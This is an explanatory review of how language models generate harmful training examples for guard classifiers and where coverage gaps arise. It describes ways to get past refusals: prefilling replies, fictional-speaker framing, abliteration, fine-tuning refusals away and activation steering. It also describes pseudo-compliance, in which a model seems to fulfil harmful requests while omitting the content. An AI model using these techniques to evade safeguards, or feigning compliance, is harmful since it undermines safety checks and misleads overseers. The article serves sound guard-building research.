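# Coverage gaps in harmful training examples written by refusal-trained and helpful-only models

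## How language models write the training data for guards

A guard is a classifier that reads a request to an AI system, or the system's reply, and judges whether it is harmful enough to block. Companies that deploy chatbots and AI agents run guards alongside the main model because the model's safety training does not stop every harmful request. An input guard checks the request before the main model sees it, and an output guard checks the reply. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a typical input guard, made by the company Astroware. It labels each request safe or unsafe and names the policy that the request seems to break. The application then decides whether to block the request, let it through or pass it to a human. A guard has to run on every message, so its makers tend to keep it small. Astroware's smaller version has 0.8 billion parameters, and the Polish guard described in *Baszta* (Górski,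 Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) has 124 million.

A guard learns from labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. Harmless text is easy to find, but many guard makers now use another language model, the generator, to write the harmful examples. The guard's harmful examples then include only what the generator wrote. If the generator refuses a subject, was not trained on a type of attack, or repeats the same few ideas, the training set has a coverage gap, meaning it lacks examples of the attacks that the generator left out.

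### Why the harmful examples are synthetic

Real harmful replies are rarer than one might expect. In *Granite Guardian*, which describes a family of guards from IBM, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of their guard on 11,000 exchanges to find hard cases for human labellers. The guard flagged only 409 replies as unsafe, even though the prompts came from a public dataset about harmlessness. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* that better safety training leaves fewer natural failures to train the next guard on.

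Most of the real material is in private conversation logs. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025), written at Apple, lists privacy compliance, coverage and adaptability among the problems that synthetic data addresses. Even a company with its own logs may find few attacks in them. To build a guard for a financial search engine at JPMorgan Chase, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (*Fence*, 2026) took 500 harmless queries from internal logs and had a generator write all 500 harmful ones.

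Labelling is also slow and often unpleasant, because somebody has to read the abuse and the self-harm requests. IBM had three people label each sample independently. Sójka, the Polish guard that Górski and colleagues compare with their own, is based on 6,885 texts, for which volunteers made more than 60,000 annotations. By comparison, Astroware's synthetic corpus has about 1.26 million records. Generated data is also easier to update when a policy changes, because the operator can rewrite the prompt and run the generator again. *BARRED* (2026) describes a method that needs only a task description and a few unlabelled examples to produce a training set for a new policy.

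Guards trained this way can perform well. Lakara and colleagues tested theirs on real queries labeled by humans. On prompt injection (text written to slip unauthorized instructions into a model's input), it reached a macro F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.73 for GPT-5.2 with a written prompt. F1 combines recall, the share of harmful examples that a guard catches, with precision, the share of flagged examples that are harmful. Macro F1 averages the scores for the safe and unsafe classes. O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) report in *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* that their synthetic data produced better guards than real training data did.

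Synthetic attacks do not look much like real ones, which is a known weakness. They are grammatical, explicit and uniform, and a guard can learn to detect those traits instead of the harm. To address this, Lakara and colleagues had a second model try to tell synthetic queries from real ones and explain its guesses. A third model used the explanations to rewrite the generator's prompt. Compared with a single pass through the generator, this raised macro F1 from 0.86 to 0.92 on prompt injection and from 0.45 to 0.66 on off-topic queries. The larger gain on off-topic queries suggests that the wording of the generator's prompt can matter a great deal.

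### From a written policy to a trained guard

The pipelines differ in detail but run in roughly the same order: policy, generator prompt, harmful requests, harmful replies, augmentation, filtering, labelling, training.

The policy defines what the guard should block. The policy used by O'Neill and colleagues consists of a name, a description, the allowed behaviours, the disallowed behaviours and, optionally, some examples. Astroware's policy is far larger, with 46 files divided into 2,940 subcategories. Each harmful subcategory lists the legitimate uses that are easiest to confuse with it, such as the work of fire investigators for arson. Most guards learn their policy in training, but OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes a guard that classifies content against whatever policy the operator supplies.

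Each generator prompt combines part of the policy with an element that changes between calls. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) had a model invent ten user personas and 200 scenarios, then asked for fifteen dialogues for each combination of persona, scenario and label (block or allow), for at most 60,000 dialogues. For *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a guard for AI agents, engineers at the Chinese company Ant Group varied the generator as well. They gave each of 160 definitions of a risky request to 74 open models, for a total of 11,840 prompts before augmentation.

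The language model then writes the harmful requests, often pairing each with a harmless counterpart. Ant Group and Astroware both ask for a counterpart that shares the harmful request's topic or vocabulary but differs in intent. Without these counterparts, a guard could score well by flagging words like "malware".

An output guard also needs examples of harmful replies, which are harder to generate because the model must write the forbidden content itself. Martin and Roger state in their prompt that replies in the "block" group must comply with the request. Padhi and colleagues gave their harmful prompts unchanged to three ordinary models and collected the answers. Their labelling guidelines included a category for refusals.

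Augmentation rewrites existing examples. IBM's team collected 24 strategies for disguising a plain harmful request, such as splitting it into innocent-looking parts or setting it in a historical period, and had a model apply them one at a time or three together. Astroware allows more than 60 such patterns, plus mechanical changes like encodings and odd spacing. It applies the same wrappers to the harmless counterparts so that the wrapper alone doesn't indicate whether a request is harmful. Translation is the other common step, with Ant Group's data covering 133 languages and Astroware's covering 46.

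Filtering and labelling tend to happen together. Programs remove near-duplicates, empty outputs and text that repeats the prompt. A second model then labels each example, and Ant Group's pipeline discards any example whose label differs from the intended one. Stray refusals need a separate filter. Astroware's team found a Swahili refusal that had passed an English keyword check and entered the data labelled as harmless. The team then compared every translation, by meaning, with a bank of typical refusals. Humans also label a small share of the data at this stage. IBM's labellers, for example, labelled about 2,000 of the synthetic pairs.

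Developers then fine-tune a small model on the remaining examples in the ordinary way. Ant Group used about 935,000 requests and 274,000 replies to train four guards. All four scored at least 94% F1 on tests that a version of the same pipeline had written. The largest guard scored 91% on material adapted from five outside datasets.

### Kinds of generator

Four kinds of model can fill the generator's role.

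- A refusal-trained model has learned to decline harmful requests, as most public chat models have. It is the easiest kind to get hold of.
- A helpful-only model has learned to follow instructions without being trained to avoid harm. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* gives the usual reason for having one: evaluators who want to know what a model could do in cybersecurity or biology cannot find out from a model that declines to answer. Zhao and Dong (2025), in *Jinx*, write that leading AI companies use such models widely as internal tools and that outside researchers mostly lack them. Martin and Roger used one "to avoid refusals", and so did Anthropic's team for *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).
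- A refusal-stripped model began as a refusal-trained one, and somebody later removed the refusals by fine-tuning it or by editing its internal activations or weights. Jinx arguably belongs here, since it is a variant of openly released models, although its makers call it helpful-only. So do many of the models that circulate as "uncensored". *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which such models rewrote 200 harmful forum posts, and 184 of the results still counted as harmful.
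- A base model has only learned to continue text. It has had no training to refuse, but none to follow instructions either, so its operator has to write the beginning of a document that an attack would plausibly complete.

The labels "refusal-trained" and "helpful-only" describe the model, but the service that hosts it can also block harmful examples. Górski and colleagues used GPT-5 through Microsoft's Azure service, which has its own content filter. For sexual content, they lost 12 samples to refusals by the model and kept 272. For self-harm, the filter let through 14 of 200 requests. They chose not to work around it and filled the category from a template that combined verbs, targets, actions and contexts. A helpful-only model behind the same filter might have produced no more self-harm examples than GPT-5 did.

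### Harm category and attack style

Harmful examples vary by harm category, such as fraud or chemical weapons, and by attack style, which is the way the request is presented. It might be a blunt question, a role-play, an encoded string, or a claim to be a doctor. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give harmful help despite its safeguards. It depends mostly on attack style, and the same style can be used for nearly any harm category.

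Guard makers have started to separate what a harmful request seeks from how it is made. *SingGuard-NSFA* sorts risky requests into five domains. Four cover what the attacker wants, and the fifth covers the attacker's methods, prompt injection and jailbreaks. The HaloGuard policy gives each subcategory separate settings for the form of the interaction, the level of detail and the format of the text.

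A training set can have many examples of a harmful topic but few in a particular style. Górski and colleagues had thousands of examples labelled as crime or hate, but most of their pool consisted of statements, while the prompts in their outside test set were orders to a model ("devise a strategy for…"), so they generated examples phrased as orders. They also searched the finished pool of 26,248 texts for prompts that tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions. They found three, all included by accident, so they make no claim about how their guard handles such prompts.

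### What makes a gap

A little notation helps to keep the causes apart. It is bookkeeping for the sake of explanation, and nobody has published it as a law. For an attack style s, let a(s) be its share of real attacks. Let g(s) be the chance that the generator attempts the style in any one sample, and r(s) the chance that such an attempt is written and kept. After n samples the training set holds about

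n · g(s) · r(s)

examples of the style. A coverage gap is a style for which a(s) is sizeable and this number is too small for the guard to learn from. The guard's overall miss rate is

Σ a(s) · (1 − recall on s),

with the sum running over all styles. Each attack counts under one style only, so a cipher inside a role-play is a style of its own. The same sums work for harm categories.

Here is an example with invented numbers, for n = 100,000.

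| Attack style | a(s) | g(s) | r(s) | Examples | Recall | Share of all attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 45,000 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Role-play | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 4,500 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Unusual cipher | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

This guard misses 14% of attacks, and more than half of those misses come from a style that makes up a tenth of the traffic. If the maker switches to a generator that never refuses, every r(s) rises to 1, and the training set gains 45,000 direct requests and five ciphers.

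How many examples are "too few" depends on the guard and the style. For Lakara and colleagues, 500 harmful examples were enough for a narrow task. A guard may also catch a style it has never seen by generalizing from others, in which case having few examples does no harm. But generalization is often partial. When Górski and colleagues tested their guard on the order-like prompts, it still ranked harmful text above harmless text fairly well, but the probabilities it gave to harmful text fell so sharply that a fixed threshold would miss much of it. In Astroware's preliminary tests, a guard trained only on English missed translated harmful prompts at a much higher rate than English ones.

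Refusals lower r, the share of requested examples that are kept, and so does a filter run by the hosting service. The loss varied widely by category in the Polish data, where r was about 0.07 for self-harm and, if refusals were the only loss, about 0.96 for sexual content. With a helpful-only generator, Martin and Roger got 53,333 of a possible 60,000 dialogues and kept 46,623 after grading, an overall r of about 0.78 across harmful and harmless dialogues. The tasks differ too much for a fair comparison of generators, but r was still below 1 when the generator didn't refuse.

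The maker's own quality checks also lower r, probably most for the attacks that matter. If a pipeline discards every example on which the labelling model disagrees with the generator, it discards attacks disguised well enough to fool the labelling model. Astroware's engineers faced a version of this problem. Their checking model could not decode encoded prompts, so they let those prompts skip the check.

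Missing knowledge lowers g. A generator that has never seen a certain cipher, or a scam that appeared after its training ended, will almost never attempt it, so g(s) is close to zero even if the model would not refuse. Repetition also lowers g. The generator could produce the style if asked for it by name, but without that instruction it keeps producing the same few styles. The HaloGuard report gives this as the reason for its 2,940 subcategories, since a coarse instruction "collapses to a few prototypical modes". A maker who supplies a list of styles, as IBM's team did with its 24 strategies, in effect sets g by hand for everything on the list and leaves the rest to the generator.

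Removing refusals therefore raises r but does not necessarily change g, and could even make g worse for some styles. Deshpande and colleagues pushed models towards toxic, sycophantic or untruthful replies, which a safety-trained model would normally avoid, by adding a vector to their internal activations. The harder they pushed, the less varied the replies became, and only 41 of the 136 settings they tried produced better training data than ordinary prompting.

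## What refusal-trained generators leave out

A refusal-trained model can openly refuse a request for harmful examples. It can also write something milder than requested, attach a warning to an otherwise harmful text, or refuse in a way that the dataset maker's filter misses. All of these lower r, the share of requested examples that reach the training set as intended, but only open refusals are easy to count.

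### Open refusal

The best recent figures come from *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which built a training set for hate-speech detectors by sending the same 155,380 prompts to each of eight models. Each prompt asked for a short monologue in which a fictional character gives private views about one of 34 identity groups, positive in half of the prompts and negative in the other half. Claude 3 Haiku returned a usable text for 12.3% of the prompts and Llama 3.1 8B for 99.2%, with the other six models in between. Most of these models date from 2024, so current ones may behave differently. Still, a dataset maker who chooses a single generator is also choosing how often prompts yield usable text, perhaps without knowing it.

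The refusal rate depends on the prompt as well as the model. When Zhang and colleagues asked directly for negative content, with no fictional speaker, GPT-4o-mini refused 96.2% of 3,400 prompts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku refused all of them. With a fictional speaker, the rates were 29.5%, 79.9% and 87.7%, respectively. The speaker may explain less of the drop than these figures suggest, because the lower rates match those of the full run, where half of the prompts asked for something positive.

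When a model openly refuses a prompt, dataset makers can usually afford to ask again. Zhang and colleagues spent about $120 in fees and 40 hours of graphics processor time on all eight models together. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026) studied a set of synthetic cyberbullying conversations whose makers reissued refused prompts until they had enough conversations. A finished dataset of this kind shows no trace of the refusals, because it contains the full quota of conversations from every model.

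### Milder text

A model can write all the examples requested and still make them mild. Kazemi and colleagues compared synthetic bullying conversations from three models with ones that teenagers had produced in supervised role-play. GPT-4o tended to suppress harmful content, and Grok-2 exaggerated the aggression. Llama 3.3 70B came closest to the teenagers, though it blurred the differences between bullies, victims and their supporters. Role-play is an imperfect stand-in for real bullying, but the three models worked from the same scenarios and roles and still produced conversations that differed in nastiness.

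Refusal counts can miss much of the difference between generators, as the *PersonaHate* data shows. Six automated judges read the finished texts, and a text counted as hateful if at least four of them agreed that it was. By that measure, 18.7% of Llama's texts were hateful, compared with 4.3% of Claude's. From identical prompts, Llama produced about 28,800 hateful texts and Claude about 820. Refusals account for a factor of eight in that 35-fold difference, and the remaining factor of four comes from what the models wrote when they did answer.

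Some of that factor of four could be selective refusal, since a model that declines mostly the negative prompts is left with the positive ones. For GPT-4o-mini, though, selective refusal can't be the whole story. It answered 109,586 prompts, and only 77,690 prompts asked for positive views, so at least 31,896 of its texts answered a negative prompt. Only 3.6% of its texts were hateful. Even if all of them came from negative prompts, at most 12% of its negative texts were hateful, while the same calculation for Llama gives about 37%. (The paper isn't entirely consistent here. A separate breakdown by type of character gives GPT-4o-mini higher rates, so the 12% is less firm than it looks.)

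It is harder to establish whether mild examples make a classifier worse. *ToxiGAN* (Li, Fillies and Paschke, 2026) kept half of the training data in each of four hate-speech datasets and replaced the rest with synthetic text from various sources. On HateXplain, a collection of posts from Twitter and Gab, a classifier trained without synthetic text scored an F1 of 34.6 on the hateful classes. Adding text from GPT-4o lowered the score to 29.3, and adding text from a small version of GPT-4.1 lowered it to 26.0. On a set of racist and sexist tweets, however, GPT-4o's text raised the score from 68.1 to 72.6.

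Li and colleagues suspect that safety training made the GPT texts fluent but diluted, though they measured toxicity only in texts from other generators. A narrow vocabulary, which a generator can have without refusing anything, explains some cases better. In *So let's replace this phrase with insult* (2025), models trained on synthetic examples to clean up toxic text did worse than one trained on human examples. The synthetic examples contained plenty of swearing, but their vocabulary was too narrow. Qwen3 32B used one swear word more than 15,000 times, over twice as often as the most common term in the human data.

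### Warnings and stray refusals

Zhang and colleagues first removed refusals by searching for typical phrases. A second filter flagged another 8.6% of outputs as refusals in substance. Some of these discussed hate speech in the abstract instead of speaking as the character, some commented on being a language model, and some did what the prompt asked and then added a disclaimer. The flagged share ranged from 0.1% for Gemini to 14.0% for Claude.

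A hateful monologue that ends with a disclaimer is still hateful, so a dataset maker who throws it out loses a real example of harmful text that contains cautious language. Such examples are already scarce. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) audited two public training sets for output guards. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labelled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled "harmful". Feng and colleagues attribute this to how makers tend to collect replies. They get harmless ones from safety-trained models, which refuse, and harmful ones from models without safety training, which don't. Guards trained on these sets can learn to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety and miss harmful replies that contain it.

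The opposite error occurs when a pipeline labels each text by what the prompt asked for. If the prompt asks for a harmful reply and the model refuses, but the pipeline doesn't detect the refusal, it enters the training set labelled as a harmful reply. An output guard trained on enough of these will start to block the main model's own refusals. In an input guard's training data, an undetected refusal is labelled as a harmful request, although no attacker would send it.

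A second labeller that reads the text without seeing the order should catch most of these, but refusals are not always obvious, even to people. The three people who labelled each of IBM's samples agreed less often about refusals than about any other category except jailbreaking. Padhi and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.689 for refusals, compared with 0.863 for violence.

Correctly labelled refusals are useful, and a guard maker can have too few of them. *Aegis2.0* (2025), which describes an NVIDIA dataset, reports that an early generator, Mistral 7B, complied with so many harmful queries that refusals were underrepresented. The makers had Gemma 2 27B write 5,200 safe replies. Some were plain refusals, and others explained the harm or steered towards a safer topic. Feng and colleagues found that guards trained on this data were much less easily misled by refusal wording.

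### Why the loss is uneven

Refusal-trained generators leave gaps in a dataset because they refuse some kinds of requests more often than others. If a generator refused every kind equally often, the dataset's maker could still get the intended dataset by paying for more requests.

| Harm category | Requests | Share written | Examples | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 1,000 | 95% | 950 | 63% |
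| Fraud | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 33% |
| Chemical weapons | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 3% |

Chemical weapons were the subject of a third of the requests but only about 3% of the resulting examples. Doubling the number of requests would double the examples in every category and leave each category's share unchanged. To get as many examples about chemical weapons as there are insults (950), the maker would have to send 19,000 requests about chemical weapons. Even then, those examples would be the ones the model was least likely to refuse, which are probably the vaguest or most innocent-looking.

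Uneven coverage results partly from what developers train their models to refuse and partly from wording. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which nine models were given the harmless task of rewriting hateful text so that it was no longer hateful. Mixtral had the lowest refusal rate of the nine on the ParaDetox dataset (3.7%) but the highest on HateXplain (32.5%), probably because HateXplain contains many more names of identity groups, which the models seem to treat as a sign of harm. The task wasn't writing examples to train a guard model, but a generator with the same habit would write the fewest examples about the groups that attackers name most explicitly.

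Refusals had a modest effect across identity groups in the *PersonaHate* data. Each group appeared in 36,560 prompts, and the eight models returned usable texts for between 56% (Jews) and 71% (men) of them. The number of hateful texts varied far more, from 854 about heterosexual people to 5,515 about Jews. Refusals can't explain that difference, since the models answered more of the prompts about heterosexual people than of those about Jews. Zhang and colleagues evened out the groups by taking at most 1,000 hateful texts and as many harmless ones from each, which cut the set from 791,283 to 67,452 texts.

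All 34 groups belong to a single harm category. The steep differences in the invented table are more plausible between categories, but little published evidence covers those. Górski and colleagues' Polish data is unusual in including counts, and its largest loss, for self-harm, came from the hosting service's filter. Padhi and colleagues describe where IBM's harmful text came from but give no refusal rate. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a family of guards from the Chinese company Alibaba, also describes the source of its harmful text without giving a refusal rate. A maker who wants to know which categories a generator will leave short of examples therefore has to count the requests sent and examples kept for each category.

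### HarmAug, a measured case from 2024

In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) measured refusal while generating training data for a guard model, then trained the guard on that data. They wanted a guard small enough to run on a phone, so they trained a 435-million-parameter model to imitate Llama Guard 3, Meta's 8-billion-parameter guard. The harmful requests in their starting dataset, WildGuardMix, weren't varied enough for the small model to generalize well. To generate more, they prompted Gemma 1.1 2B, a small refusal-trained model from Google, with a few existing requests as examples.

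In a test with 10,000 samples, Lee and colleagues found that plain prompting produced a request only 13.02% of the time. The figure rose to 96.81% when they made the model's reply start as if it had already agreed. They detected refusals by matching stock phrases, so any output without such a phrase would count as a success, even if the request was toned down or useless.

At a 13% yield, collecting 100,000 requests would take about 768,000 attempts instead of about 103,000, which is practical with a model this small. A harder problem is that the 13% may differ from the rest if they are just the requests Gemma was least likely to refuse. The test counted successes but did not compare their topics.

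For the main run, Lee and colleagues had Gemma write 100,000 harmful requests and made three versions of each: one with a refusal written by Llama 3 8B, one with a harmful reply written by a refusal-stripped version of Llama 2, and one with no reply, so that the guard would also learn to judge requests on their own. When they grouped the requests by similarity, the original data formed 65 clusters, and the original and new data together formed 332.

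The rise is large, but a clustering program can find more clusters simply because it has more text. The clusters also reflect topics better than attack styles, and the finished guard still did badly on encoded attacks.

Llama Guard 3 labelled all the new examples, so its mistakes became part of the training data. If Llama Guard 3 labelled a harmful request as harmless, the small guard was trained to do the same. This is a concern because Llama Guard 3 scored an F1 of only 0.49 on ToxicChat, a test made of user requests to a chatbot. The small guard scored 0.63 on the same test, so it did not repeat all of Llama Guard 3's errors, probably in part because it also learned from WildGuardMix's own labels.

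Lee and colleagues trained guards on between 20,000 and 100,000 synthetic examples. They scored the guards by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a guard separates harmful from harmless text across all thresholds. The average score was highest with 100,000 examples, but each addition helped less than the one before. Lee and colleagues suggest that some of the new examples were redundant. Gemma was hardly refusing by then, so refusals probably don't explain the slowdown.

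### Requests and replies

One objection to worrying about refusals is that they mainly limit training examples for output guards. A harmful reply has to contain the forbidden content, but a harmful request, such as asking how to make a poison, does not. On this view, a refusal-trained model can write most of the examples an input guard needs.

Two guard-model projects avoided refusal-trained models when generating harmful replies. Qwen3Guard's developers had language models write requests from sample prompts and keyword lists, but switched to base models for unsafe replies because safety-trained ones "rarely generate unsafe output". Lee and colleagues similarly used a refusal-trained model for the requests and one with its refusal behavior removed for the harmful replies.

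But Gemma's 13% yield was for requests, not replies, so refusal-trained models do decline to write requests, at least when the prompt openly asks for harmful ones. The distinction between requests and replies also matters less in categories where the wording itself is harmful. A request to polish an abusive message contains the abuse, and a generator that avoids slurs will avoid them in requests too.

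Lee and colleagues' results on each test give some idea of how much synthetic data could improve input guards. The scores are AUPRC for the small guard trained with and without that data.

| Test | What the guard judges | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | Request | 0.787 | 0.879 |
| ToxicChat | Request | 0.684 | 0.755 |
| HarmBench | Request and reply | 0.881 | 0.884 |
| WildGuardMix | Request and reply | 0.834 | 0.827 |

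Nearly all of the improvement is on requests, which suggests that input guards did not already have the training examples they needed. But the results don't justify crediting the whole gain to overcoming refusals. Lee and colleagues did not train a guard on requests obtained by plain prompting, which would have been the direct comparison. Random word swaps, insertions and deletions on the existing data, which need no generator, raised the average from 0.796 to 0.816 on their own. This was about half the gain of the full method, which reached 0.836. The flat scores on replies are also ambiguous, because the guard was already doing better there and had trained on data much like the WildGuardMix test.

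Output guards don't necessarily end up with larger gaps than input guards, even though harmful replies are probably harder to get than harmful requests. Developers notice at once when a generator won't write harmful replies, and they find another one, as Qwen3Guard's developers did. But if a generator writes plenty of requests and only a few about certain subjects, the dataset is still full, and developers have no obvious reason to look further.

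## What changes when the generator does not refuse

A dataset maker whose generator refuses too often can switch to one that doesn't. This raises r, the share of requested examples that reach the training set, and may be enough to fill a category that the old generator left nearly empty. But most ways of removing refusals also change the model in other ways. Some refusals remain, and a generator that complies doesn't necessarily write anything harmful. Two studies trained classifiers on data from different generators, and neither found that less restricted generation reliably produced better data.

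### Ways to get an unrestricted generator

A developer makes a helpful-only model by training a base model as usual but leaving out the training to avoid harm. Nobody edits the finished model, so there is no obvious reason for its knowledge or coherence to suffer, but its outputs may still become less varied. Deshpande and colleagues cite earlier findings that post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat model, makes a model's outputs more alike as a group, even when each output seems varied on its own. Helpful-only training is a form of post-training, so it probably has some of this effect.

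A base model has had no post-training, so it should have a wider range of styles, but it is worse at following instructions. A prompt for ten scam messages might produce a news article about scams instead. A base model may also refuse some requests. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found that base models in Alibaba's Qwen family refused some harmful requests, which suggests they had some safety training.

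Outsiders who want a model that follows instructions usually start from a finished chat model and remove its refusals. One way is to fine-tune it on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. According to Orgad and colleagues, a handful of examples can be enough. Lee and colleagues generated harmful replies with a Llama 2 model that had been fine-tuned on 100. With so few examples, a model could easily learn their tone and format as well as compliance. The fine-tuning also risks emergent misalignment, in which training on bad behaviour in one narrow area makes a model misbehave in unrelated ones. A generator with this fault might include bad advice in replies meant as harmless examples.

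The other common way, called abliteration, is to edit the weights directly. In many chat models, refusal depends largely on one direction in the internal activations, a pattern that is strong when the model is about to refuse and weak otherwise. An edit that stops the model from producing this pattern removes most refusals without further training.

Abliteration can damage reasoning. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), four reasoning models generally did worse on tests of competition mathematics, graduate-level science and difficult general reasoning after abliteration. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) describes multi-step arithmetic as especially sensitive, because a small disturbance in one step carries through to the answer. For a dataset maker, this probably matters most in technical harm categories, because a realistic reply about malware requires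 much more reasoning than an insult.

People who remove a model's refusals may not notice that they have also made it less capable. Their tools typically check how far the edit has shifted the model's probabilities for the first token of a reply. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) found that keeping this shift small did not limit the loss of ability, so a model can pass the check and still be noticeably worse.

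Tests of ability can also miss changes in how a model responds. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) gave two models, and versions of them edited to remove refusals, the same briefings on 60 companies listed in Warsaw and asked whether each share price would rise or fall. None of the models refused, but the edited versions predicted a rise more often, by 12 percentage points for Gemma and 7 for Qwen. They also criticized their own decisions at greater length but with fewer words of doubt, which fell from 3.5 per hundred to 1.3 for Qwen. They still followed instructions well, though the edited Gemma's answers were slightly less precise.

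If a stripped model writes the harmful replies and an ordinary chat model writes the harmless ones, a lack of hedging becomes a sign of harm, and the guard partly learns to tell the two generators apart. Fafuła's task was very different from writing harmful text, so the difference between the models may be larger or smaller when they write such text. Martin and Roger avoided the problem by having the same helpful-only model write both kinds of dialogue, as did Anthropic's team for *Constitutional Classifiers*.

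Activation steering changes a model's activations as it writes, without changing its weights. The operator estimates a direction for a concept such as toxicity from contrasting examples, then adds a multiple of it to the activations at each step. The prompt doesn't have to ask for anything harmful. Deshpande and colleagues gave their steered models ordinary instructions, such as continuing a sentence, and relied on the added vector to produce the fault. Steering tends to make the text less coherent and less varied, and their experiments show how much this matters for a classifier.

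### Refusals that survive

Editing a model to stop it from refusing doesn't remove all of its refusals. Young used the same tool to edit five pairs of open models, each with an older and a newer release, and sent each model 972 harmful prompts. After edits that remove refusal directions, the newer release's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the older one's to 37 points above it. With a method that optimizes the weights without looking for a direction, the range was from 26 points below to 34 points above, though this came from a single run per model. One edit left Gemma 4 31B refusing more often than before.

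The Gemma results are the most relevant to coverage. After the direction-based edits, the newer Gemma kept more refusal overall than the older one, but only because of a set of prompts asking for malicious code. On the public prompt sets, it kept less. A dataset maker who tested the newer model on a public set could conclude that the refusals were mostly gone, then order a malware dataset and get too few examples. Counting stock refusal phrases would not be very precise either, since in Young's tests the count differed from an automatic judge's verdict by about 7 points per model on average.

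In an appendix to *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's team warn that helpful-only models "may occasionally generate refusals or irrelevant content", and that leaving such text in the training data can make the classifier worse. They used another language model to filter out refusals. The appendix doesn't report how often the models refused or how much the classifier suffered, and the team acknowledge that they didn't test all of its advice in controlled experiments. Still, irrelevant text should do the same sort of damage as a mislabelled refusal. For example, a paragraph about gardening that is labelled as a harmful reply would teach the classifier to block gardening.

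Filtering fixes the labels but doesn't replace the missing examples. Here is a case with invented numbers.

| Harm category | Replies requested | Refused | Left after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 1,000 | 20 | 980 |
| Malware | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |

After filtering, every remaining reply has the right label, but the set has 300 fewer malware examples than the maker wanted. The remaining 700 may well be enough, but the lost 300 are unlikely to be a random sample. They are the requests that triggered the model's remaining refusal training, perhaps the most explicit ones or those that ask for working code. If nearly all the missing examples are of one type, the guard will have seen almost none of that type. To find out, the maker has to keep the discarded refusals and look at what the requests had in common. Asking the same generator again may not help much, since it is likely to refuse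 the same requests.

Quality control can also leave a gap near the policy boundary. Martin and Roger instructed their generator to avoid grey areas, then had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, grade each dialogue on six yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it involved deception or had a legitimate purpose. Anthropic's appendix similarly recommends checking that harmless queries aren't close to the boundary, where labels are unreliable. Both are sensible ways to keep labels clean, but attackers have good reason to work near the boundary, and a guard trained only on clear cases has to extrapolate there. Refusals don't cause this gap, so a more compliant generator wouldn't reduce it.

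### Pseudo-compliance

A generator can also write a reply that seems to fulfil a harmful request but contains nothing a malicious user could use. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) calls this pseudo-compliance. A typical example is a program with a confident introduction and tidy settings but only a comment where the harmful code should be. In a soft refusal, by contrast, the model openly steers towards something safe. A refusal filter will probably miss pseudo-compliance because the text contains no refusal, and a labelling model that goes mainly by topic will mark it as harmful.

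The models in that study are unusual because they had no working refusals and the researchers then trained them so that a harm detector reading their activations would stop firing. In the versions the researchers selected, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the replies to harmful prompts. Soft refusals, pseudo-compliance and broken text replaced much of the harmful compliance. An ordinary stripped model hasn't had this training, so it is unlikely to produce pseudo-compliance at the same rate.

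But there are other reasons to expect some of it. Orgad and colleagues found that writing harmful replies depends on at most about 0.001% of a model's weights, and that these are largely separate from whatever makes the model refuse. When they disabled both, the model often answered harmful requests with incoherent text instead of a refusal or a harmful reply. Young cites a less drastic example, in which removing a refusal direction raised a model's unsafe compliance much more, from 0.10 to 0.47, than its score on a security task, which rose only slightly, from 0.46 to 0.50.

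Some pseudo-compliance may even be deliberate. Young describes a defence that trains a model so that most of its answers to hazardous requests are false once its refusals are removed, without trying to prevent the removal. Anyone who removed the refusals and used the model as a generator would get plausible technical text with the wrong content, and might need an expert to spot the errors.

Pseudo-compliance trains an output guard on the wrong cues. The guard should react to content that would help someone do harm. If an example is labeled "harmful" but lacks that content, the guard can learn only from what remains, such as the topic, the eager opening and the numbered steps. It will then tend to flag harmless instructions that look similar. It may also miss a reply that gives the dangerous detail in one plain sentence, because few of its harmful examples looked like that.

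In a possibly related result, Anthropic's output guard did better on a test set built from unfamiliar jailbreaks than on one built from familiar ones. One hypothesis the team gives is that the unfamiliar jailbreaks made the main model's replies less capable, and that the guard rated those replies as more suspicious. If so, the guard did better on replies that would have been less useful to an attacker. The team also notes that the jailbreaks were new to the input guard but not necessarily to the output guard.

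How much the accuracy of a generated example matters depends on the policy. An operator who wants to block anything that resembles a malware tutorial can correctly label a useless one as harmful. For chemical weapons, the danger depends on correct details, and a labelling model may be unable to identify which details are correct. Anthropic's grading rubrics sometimes failed to make even a simpler distinction, between general information and specific, actionable content. Accuracy matters less for input guards, because a request can be harmful without containing any expertise.

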